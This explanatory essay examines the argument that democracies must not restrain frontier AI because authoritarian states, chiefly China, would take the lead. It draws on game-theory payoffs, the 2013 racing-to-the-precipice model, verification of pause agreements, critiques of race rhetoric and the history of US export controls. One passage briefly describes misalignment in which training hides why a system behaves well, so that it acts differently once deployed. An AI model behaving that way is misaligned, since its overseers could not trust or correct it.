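# The AI race between democracies and authoritarian states, and what it does to calls for restraint

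## The race argument and the terms it uses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, opposes stopping or pausing the development of artificial intelligence. One reason he gave, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Politicians, strategists and other company leaders often reason in the same way. The race argument, as they make it, is that democracies should not restrain their AI development because authoritarian rivals would then take the lead. By democracies they usually mean the United States and its allies, and by authoritarian states they usually mean China, less often Russia. They mainly want to protect frontier AI from restraint, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

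Amodei stops short of the full conclusion. The same essay calls for slowing down enough to build AI safely, and it gives two further reasons against a halt: AI's benefits, and a belief that people can build it safely. But the quoted line carries most of the race argument in compressed form. Spelled out, the steps are:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever controls it.
2. Authoritarian governments will pursue it whatever democracies do.
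3. An authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one.
4. Restraint by democracies would therefore hand authoritarian governments that lead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the view to argue against it, and they add the assumption that very powerful AI is feasible soon. If it were many decades off, few people would feel much urgency about who develops it first.

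### Power, and who holds it

People who make the argument differ on how much power they expect AI to confer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines one nation's military owning a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" while other nations have nothing comparable. The other nations would be like mice at war with humans. The owner could command swarms of armed drones, read the world's electronic communications to identify dissenters, and sway people's opinions with individually tailored propaganda. AI also helps build the next generation of AI, so a country with a slight lead might extend it until no other country could catch up.

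In its strongest form, this argument holds that AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote Bostrom, think the word "race" only fits if something like this is at stake. A race has an end, they argue, which is why nobody speaks of a race for GDP, and if AI confers less than domination, a country that falls behind can still catch up later. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes a version of the race argument but warns that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Anthropic expects a continuing contest in which the leading side shapes the rules. The leader would have less power than under Bostrom's definition, and falling behind for a few years would be less final.

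The race argument assumes that somebody controls the AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. It can fail because designers specify the wrong goal, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). It can also fail because training rewards the right behaviour without revealing why the system behaves that way, so the system acts quite differently once it is in use. A country that built a badly misaligned superintelligence first would gain no advantage from it. Many people who favour racing accept that this danger exists but weigh it against the danger of losing. Some add that researchers learn how to align powerful systems by working on the most advanced ones.

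### Whether the rival would stop

Amodei wrote in January that if all companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". His reasons were the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement. Anthropic likewise describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to lead, and cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to a plan announced by Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology firm Alibaba, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

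Spending on that scale is good evidence that Chinese firms and officials want powerful AI, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if the United States stopped. The evidence on Beijing's aims is also contested. The race argument relies heavily on the phrase "whatever democracies do". A more cautious version would say only that authoritarian governments are pursuing advanced AI now, while their rivals pursue it too.

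The gap between the two versions matters because of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Suppose American officials speed up AI development because they fear China. Chinese officials see this, cannot be sure that it is defensive, and speed up too. Each side now has better grounds for its fear, although neither wanted the contest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rest much of their case on this possibility. They decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, but they deny that any rival is certain to, and they think that holding back makes the rival substantially less likely to race. Someone who accepts the second step as written would not be persuaded, since that step assumes the rival's pace does not depend on anyone else's.

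### Why it matters who leads

Today's autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei and Anthropic both fear that AI would remove this limit, because a government could then watch and punish its citizens without many human enforcers. Amodei also fears that such a government would turn the same tools on other countries, which at worst could lead to a global dictatorship.

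Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two arguments. The first appeals to national self-interest, since a hostile state with a decisive strategic advantage would be a grave threat to one's own country. The second is the moral argument that the world as a whole would be much better off if a democracy won. Both require only that a democratic lead be safer than the alternative, not that it be safe. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, but he ranks democracies with competitive AI second, ahead of the AI companies themselves. He worries that because AI tools need so few people to operate them, a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from using its army and intelligence services against its own population.

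The labels can also be disputed. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates the world's political systems, reported in its *Democracy Report 2026* that the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than half a century. *Losing Liberal Democracy*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, notes that V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, not as an autocracy. A person can therefore accept the rating and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, though the contrast is less sharp than the labels suggest.

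In the race argument, "authoritarian states" mostly means China. V-Dem counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but hardly any of them figure in the argument. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using the word "authoritarian" at all. It replies to Amodei that the word describes a country's internal order, whereas the question for outsiders is whether the country is aggressive. Amodei partly answers this by writing that even if no power could overpower the others, the world might divide into autocratic spheres whose populations could never free themselves, which would also be terrible. This is a reason to care about people who live under autocracy, but it does not show that democracies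 are in danger. To show that, the argument also needs the claim that a leading autocracy would use its AI against other countries.

### How much restraint the lead can pay for

A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. Restraint ends the lead only if it lasts long enough for the rival to catch up, so the race argument depends a good deal on how long the lead is and what sustains it.

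Anthropic says the American lead in AI rests mainly on compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. The most advanced chips come from companies in the United States and allied countries. The American government tries to keep them from Chinese laboratories through export controls, which are limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or related services to a rival. In May 2026 Anthropic put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thought that tighter controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei would have democracies use such a lead to build AI more carefully while still arriving first. He can therefore make the race argument and also call for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

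The economist Li Gan has worked out how a rival closes in on a leader that stops. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, here meaning the spread of the leader's methods. If the leader halts, and the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, the time until the follower catches up is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

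where G is the gap in capability at the moment of the halt, a is the progress that the follower makes each month by its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Once the leader stands still there is less and less left to learn, and the follower slows down. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest.

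Gan's worked example has a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements of China. In the model, they are consistent only if 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. A follower that relied entirely on its own research, at constant speed, would catch up in about six months. Either way, the leader can pause for only a limited time before the follower catches up. The race argument is strongest against a long or open-ended halt, and much weaker against a delay of some weeks by a country that is many months ahead.

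### Stopping alone and stopping together

So far the argument concerns unilateral restraint, which means slowing or stopping without a promise that rivals will do the same. Coordinated restraint means slowing or stopping under an agreement that binds rivals too. If both sides stop, the lead stays roughly the same, and the argument's fourth step no longer applies. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman accordingly describe the American choice as one between seeking unilateral advantage and building a system of international control that includes China.

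The difference is easy to see in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent how supporters of racing see the situation. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. The numbers only rank the outcomes for each country.

| | B holds back | B races |
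|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It supports the race argument against stopping alone and also shows why two rivals might want an agreement.

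Ruling out the agreement as well requires a further premise, that the rival would refuse to sign or would sign and cheat. This premise needs its own evidence, even if "whatever democracies do" is read strictly enough to include it, because China might behave differently under a treaty with inspections than it would if the United States simply stopped. Amodei's January remark about enforcement supplies a premise of this kind. By September he was proposing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking into account how hard it is to check compliance.

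How much the parties would have to check depends on what they want. In the table, each country would cheat even if it were sure that the other was keeping its word. If the 4 were anything between 2 and 3, that temptation would disappear. A country confident that its rival would hold back would do best by holding back too, and would race only out of fear that the rival would not, so the obstacle would be trust. Roussel and colleagues find both situations in a model of two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence, where racing is assumed to carry a 15% chance of catastrophe. Which one arises depends largely on how bad the states think losing control of the AI would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If they think it would be only mildly bad and they are nearly level, both race. If they think it would be worse, they face the problem of trust. If they think it would be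 bad enough, each prefers to pause even while the other races, so the case against unilateral restraint fails too. Under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, which makes agreement harder. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing.

If countries are still tempted to cheat on an agreement, each needs a way to verify that the others are keeping it. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause, which Gan uses as a test case, would have each country declare its compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited facilities. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, calls for at least enough trust for the major powers to agree to such inspections. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would necessarily accept the monitoring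 required. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not easily count.

Imperfect verification can deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from an agreement that both sides keep, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 if the other side discovers the advance in time and the race resumes. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, a country does no better on average by cheating than by keeping the agreement. That threshold is low, perhaps too low for a nervous government, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

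The harder problem in the model is that compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later can advance faster. The follower needs twelve months to catch the paused leader at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Because the other side has less time to respond, monitoring must become more intensive. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, or about 32 months if its cost is halved. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs, so they should not be given much weight. But they suggest a version of the further premise that does not depend on bad faith at the outset. Both governments might sign sincerely, and the agreement might still stop being worth its cost before the safety work was finished.

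## 2013 to 2018: a model of racing and the first warnings about the word "race"

The worry that competition makes AI developers careless is older than the present contest between the United States and China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how much safety rival developers would give up to finish first. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The competitors in the model are "teams", which could be companies or countries, and the model does not distinguish democracies from autocracies.

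### How the model works

Each team has a capability, c, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI succeeds is the winning team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's successful AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed that kind of preference, and Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks,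 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang comparing AI racing with it.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They can reach it gradually, as one team trims its precautions a little and the others respond, until a further cut would do a team more harm than good. Each team can choose any degree of caution, unlike the states in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, which can only race or hold back.

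### What a lead buys

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. So the follower compares two options:

- Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e.
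- Overtaking is worth just under s − D, because the follower would then win but would succeed only that often.

The follower stays back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result.

The lead and the precautions share a scale, so a lead of 0.2 is worth as much speed as a team gains by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. With that lead, the formula gives:

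| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, when the leader's safety is 0.5, the follower gets 0.3 whether it stays back or overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.36 by staying back and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. In the top row, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and would drop every precaution for a chance of winning, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

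The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows, so hostility alone raises the chance of disaster from zero to four in five.

The model partly supports the race argument. Amodei hopes that democracies can use a lead to build AI more carefully, and in the model safety rises in proportion to the lead. But a policy that lengthens the lead may also make the rival more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grows from 0.4 to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5. Export controls could plausibly have both effects, and the model can't be used to estimate their relative size.

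Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of hostility, e, but the follower weighs its options using only its own. If an American team led today's race, its room for caution would therefore depend on how Beijing regards an American victory, and hardly at all on how Washington regards a Chinese one. A leader that seemed likely to use its AI to dominate the follower would reduce its own room for caution. Armstrong and colleagues suggest remedies such as building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, all of which work by lowering e.

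### More teams and more information

In the general case, the model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability largely determines who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, teams win by cutting corners, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to abandon precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, because it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

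They solve the model for three states of knowledge. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the table, adding teams raises the risk except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five. Outside this case, the paper advises encouraging groups to merge.

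The researchers were surprised to find that teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind, but a team without this information can't react to either situation. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much skill matters.

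Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance described AI research in 2013 fairly well, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Companies now publish test scores for their models, and Anthropic estimates the American lead in months, so the present contest looks more like the bottom row. Secrecy would not obviously help. Armstrong and colleagues also note that it can get in the way of the trust that agreements need. But rivals would learn more about each other from inspections under a pause, which could make a later race more dangerous if the agreement broke down.

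### What the model leaves out

Every team in the model is already racing and none can drop out, so the model cannot show whether a rival would stop if the leader did. The race argument depends on that question. Teams receive their capability by chance and cannot raise it by spending more. They choose only once, so they cannot build a reputation, reward restraint or punish cheating. They cannot bargain, although the paper mentions agreements as a way of escaping a dangerous equilibrium. A follower also cannot copy the leader, although it does in Gan's model of a pause. Copying would shrink the lead, but it might also spread the leader's safety methods.

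Later researchers relaxed the one-shot assumption. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds. The fastest participant in each round earns a small benefit, and whoever completes the last step wins a much larger prize. Going faster may require ignoring safety or ethical procedures, so participants can benefit from cutting corners long before the race ends. This is closer to the AI business, where companies earn money from each model along the way.

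The formula D/e is best read as showing the direction of hostility's effect and the reason for it. The percentages should not be taken as forecasts, because nobody has measured e for Beijing or Washington, and real leads do not come on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Putin's remark

In the summer of 2017, people who worried about racing were still thinking largely about companies. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discussed the "Race Avoidance" principle, that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The article was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and discussed competition for money, prestige and market power.

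That September the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told schoolchildren on the first day of the Russian school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He was not announcing a programme, and in a less famous part of the remarks he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led.

The one sentence travelled without the rest. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, a set of slides on racing and cooperating, put it beside a line about building "China's first-mover advantage", an aim of the plan that China's government had published in July 2017. By April 2019 the view had become commonplace in the world's capitals, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

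The remark is weak evidence for the race argument. It states the first step, that AI will give great power to whoever controls it, in about the strongest form possible, but it doesn't address what Russia, let alone China, would do if democracies held back. Its effect on listeners may matter more. A government that believes the winner will rule the world has little to hope for from a rival's success, even a safe one, which in the 2013 model means an enmity close to 1.

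### The danger of race talk

By mid-November 2017, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, had written a paper about language of this kind, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Ó hÉigeartaigh already knew the 2013 model, whose authors thank him for helpful discussions. He and Cave accept that the talk reflected something real, since companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and China and other states had announced ambitious goals. But they treat the race narrative as a separate danger from an actual race.

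They presented the paper in New Orleans in February 2018, at a new conference on AI, ethics and society, where it shared the prize for best paper. Abel (2018), a computer scientist who was in the audience, recorded in *AAAI 2018 Notes* how they grouped the risks. Talk of a race can by itself hinder the broad debate that AI needs and start a race that did not exist. In an actual race, developers also cut corners on safety and real conflict becomes more likely. If somebody wins, power is concentrated in the winner's hands, which risks abuse and further conflict.

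The 2013 model covers only the corner-cutting, since it assumes the teams are already racing. But talk of a race might make existing rivals more hostile, which raises e, or persuade another country to join, which adds a team, and in the model either change usually increases the risk. So proof that China is racing would not show that such talk is harmless, because it could still be making the race worse.

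Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to offer policymakers other ways of describing AI, for instance as a project for the global good, or as a field in which countries cooperate on safety-critical systems. They argued that if the power and benefits of AI were widely shared, who developed it first would matter less. They also thought that even talking about how powerful AI could become might be hazardous. People who warn that superintelligence could take over the world run this risk too, because they also draw attention to what it could do for its owner.

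The warnings are weakest on causation, because talk of a race and racing itself tend to appear together and each could be producing the other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's examples, the competition for researchers and China's stated goals, would prompt talk of a race even if the talk did no harm. A supporter of racing could also argue that a rival who is already racing will not slow down because Americans choose gentler words. To answer that, critics of race talk would have to show that Chinese officials changed their plans in response to it.

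Later critics mostly extended the warning without testing it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), a review of 21 sets of ethical guidelines, adopts the distinction between a race narrative and an actual race, and holds that either one makes precautions and dialogue less likely. Hagendorff also thought a race had long been under way, driven partly by constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe and by each one's fear of being inferior. Chatham House (2023), the London think tank, warned that states might sidestep ethical principles altogether if gaining an advantage seemed urgent enough, or treat those principles only as a way to get ahead. More recently, a series of essays from Cambridge, reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argued that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because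 it can become self-fulfilling.

In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave presented talk of a race as partly a response to real changes, including changes in China. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This claim is much stronger, though it covers only a race to superintelligence, and it depends on contested evidence about what Beijing wants.

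Other writers doubted that there was a single race. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races and said the media were wrong to expect a face-off between the United States and China. It compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology that many countries would develop for many uses, and stressed that AI is software, unlike battleships or nuclear weapons. If that is right, no single lead can be put into a formula such as D/e, because a country may be ahead in one use of AI and behind in another. The contrast with hardware is less convincing now that a lead in frontier AI depends so heavily on chips.

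## 2017 to 2022: how Washington came to see a race with China

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Within two weeks DigiChina, a group of researchers who follow Chinese technology policy, published it in English as *Full Translation* (2017). That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a Washington audience his own summary of the plan's timetable, which Defense One reported in *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

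| By | The State Council's aim | Core AI industry | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | World-leading in general, and the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | "they will dominate the industries" |

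Schmidt's first line is fair and his last is only slightly overstated, but his line about 2025 leaves out the plan's word "some". Others gave too early a final date. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years before the State Council's target.

Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said in Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence Sputnik Moment Is Now* (2017) that the plan reminded him of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations and promising to bury the West. Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race", but both men wanted the United States to have its own AI strategy.

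The translators read the plan more calmly. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers called it "not a moonshot". He thought it was closer to a wish list, with some passages included only to please ministries and little about how to reach its goals beyond spending money. He expected China to spend the money, but thought its leaders cared mostly about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the plan was shaped by a science ministry that was losing influence, and they expected private companies to matter more than planners. Elsa Kania took the ambition more seriously and thought China might overtake the United States. By December the industry ministry already had a three-year action plan, which Triolo and Kania put into English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2017).

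The text supports both readings. The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also called AI "a new focus of international competition" and justified the plan partly by saying that developed countries were trying to seize the initiative. Chinese planners were reacting to foreign strategies much as Schmidt soon reacted to theirs, which is how a security dilemma starts. But they already wanted to lead in AI before Schmidt's speech, so American talk of a race after July 2017 cannot have created that wish.

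### Companies find a use for the race

Starting in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, reportedly told American intelligence officials repeatedly that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When officials asked for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* summarises the investigation by *The New Yorker* that reported this.

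An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. Landymore writes that the official thought Altman had made it all up. The quotation doesn't quite support that, since Altman could have believed a rumour and still used it as a sales pitch. But neither account suggests that he had evidence.

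OpenAI's leaders also discussed what colleagues called the "countries plan". According to Landymore, Greg Brockman, Altman's second-in-command, mused about playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. The company dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. A company that sells to states in such a dilemma can gain from a race even though the states lose, so its executives have a reason to talk up a race whether or not they believe in one.

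Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a milder argument about China in April 2018. He was testifying to the Senate because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. According to CNN's transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but said American companies must still be able to innovate there, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

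*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from the AI news site Transformer, treats this as an early case of a technology company invoking China to head off oversight. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and it is sceptical of the race argument. Still, Zuckerberg's answer has the same structure as that argument, applied to a privacy rule years before anyone applied it to a pause in frontier AI.

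The commercial worry had some basis. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* reported that the Chinese facial-recognition company SenseTime had just raised $600 million, and that another Chinese company, Face++, had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a computer-vision contest. The article attributed part of their advantage to their work for the Chinese state, which used facial recognition in policing. If American law had to allow the same uses, Americans' privacy would be limited by how China treated its own citizens.

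VentureBeat repeated the futurist Amy Webb's forecast that China would surpass the rest of the world in AI by the end of 2018. China did not, and Schmidt's forecast for 2025 was also wrong, at least for frontier AI, where American models kept their lead.

### The Commission and the contest of values

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, with Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair. Its 15 members included Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle, whose companies both sold computing services to the government. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, noted that people had seen the commission's work from the start as a drive to secure American leadership in a competition. The commissioners were better placed to advise on how to compete than to ask whether the United States was really in a race.

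NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, concluded that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It said China was "organized, resourced, and determined to win" and could surpass the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described China as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

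The commissioners wanted a great deal of money:

- For civilian AI research, they asked Congress to double federal spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.
- For military AI research, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported, they proposed $8 billion a year by 2025.
- For chip factories in the United States, Schmidt and Work suggested perhaps $35 billion, because a single plant in Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced chips.

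The two research budgets add up to the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions to follow.

NSCAI supported some restraint. It wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same promise from Russia and China, and to discuss with competitors how AI might destabilise a crisis. But it rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor, at that time, in America's interest.

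Congress never came near the civilian research target. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts that spending at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, when the Commission's schedule called for $16 billion. Private companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024. Congress did fund chip factories through the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. One might expect a government that believed it was in a race for survival to spend more on research, though its members could reasonably have thought that private investment was enough.

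In a 2021 essay for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world, Schmidt reused the phrase "organized, resourced, and determined", but now described "the entire democratic world" as at risk rather than only the United States. He wrote that AI underpinned a contest of values between democracy and authoritarianism, and that China was using it to bring in a new form of authoritarian rule. In 2017 he had mostly talked about a country losing its advantage. His new argument gave other democracies a reason to want an American lead too, and gave Americans who cared little about national advantage a moral reason to want one.

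### What people knew about AI and repression

The best evidence of China's intentions at home was the State Council's 2017 plan, which recommended using AI to detect "group cognition and psychological changes" and called the technology irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. Kania reported that year that the authorities already used facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents, and had begun trying to predict crimes. By 2021 the gravest case was the western region of Xinjiang, where police used a data platform to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for questioning and detention. The evidence that the state used such tools was strong, but it was much less clear how well they worked across a country of 1.4 billion people.

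Schmidt and Work wrote that China used AI for repression "at home and, increasingly, abroad". The claim about other countries was weaker, and their letter gives no examples of it. Chinese companies did sell facial recognition and camera systems to foreign governments, but so did companies from democracies, and a sale does not show that Beijing controls how the buyer uses the equipment.

In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a Senate committee that Facebook had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools. She also alleged that the company had misled Congress about its dealings with China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. These are one former insider's allegations, and they concern censorship software in general more than AI. If they are true, Facebook had been helping the same state that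 Zuckerberg warned senators about as a competitor.

This supports the race argument's premise that an authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one, but it gives less support to the argument's conclusion. The police in Xinjiang relied on cameras, databases and fairly ordinary software that they already had, and an American lead in frontier AI would not have taken those away. NSCAI's chapter on protecting technology recommended a more direct remedy, targeted controls to keep high-end American AI chips from being used in human rights abuses, but the government chose a much broader policy.

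### October 2022

On 7 October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration announced new export controls on China. Wilse-Samson, in *High Technology Competition*, lists their main parts. Companies could no longer sell China the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, or advanced chipmaking equipment. Americans could no longer help Chinese firms develop advanced semiconductors. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extended the controls to goods that foreign companies made with American technology.

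China already lacked extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML supplied. As van Gerven explains in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, the Dutch government let ASML's export licence for China lapse in 2019 under American pressure. NSCAI wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny China older but still advanced lithography tools too, by refusing export licences for any equipment that could make chips at the 16-nanometre level or below.

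Triolo, who had helped translate the 2017 plan, traces the controls to two ideas in a 2025 essay for The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*. One is compute governance, the view that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Triolo writes that researchers first discussed this as a way to stop anyone from misusing AI, and only later focused on China. The other is the choke point, a step in a supply chain that a few countries control and others cannot easily replace. In a September 2022 speech that tied advanced computing to national security, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. Eighteen months earlier, NSCAI had asked for a lead of at least two generations in chips.

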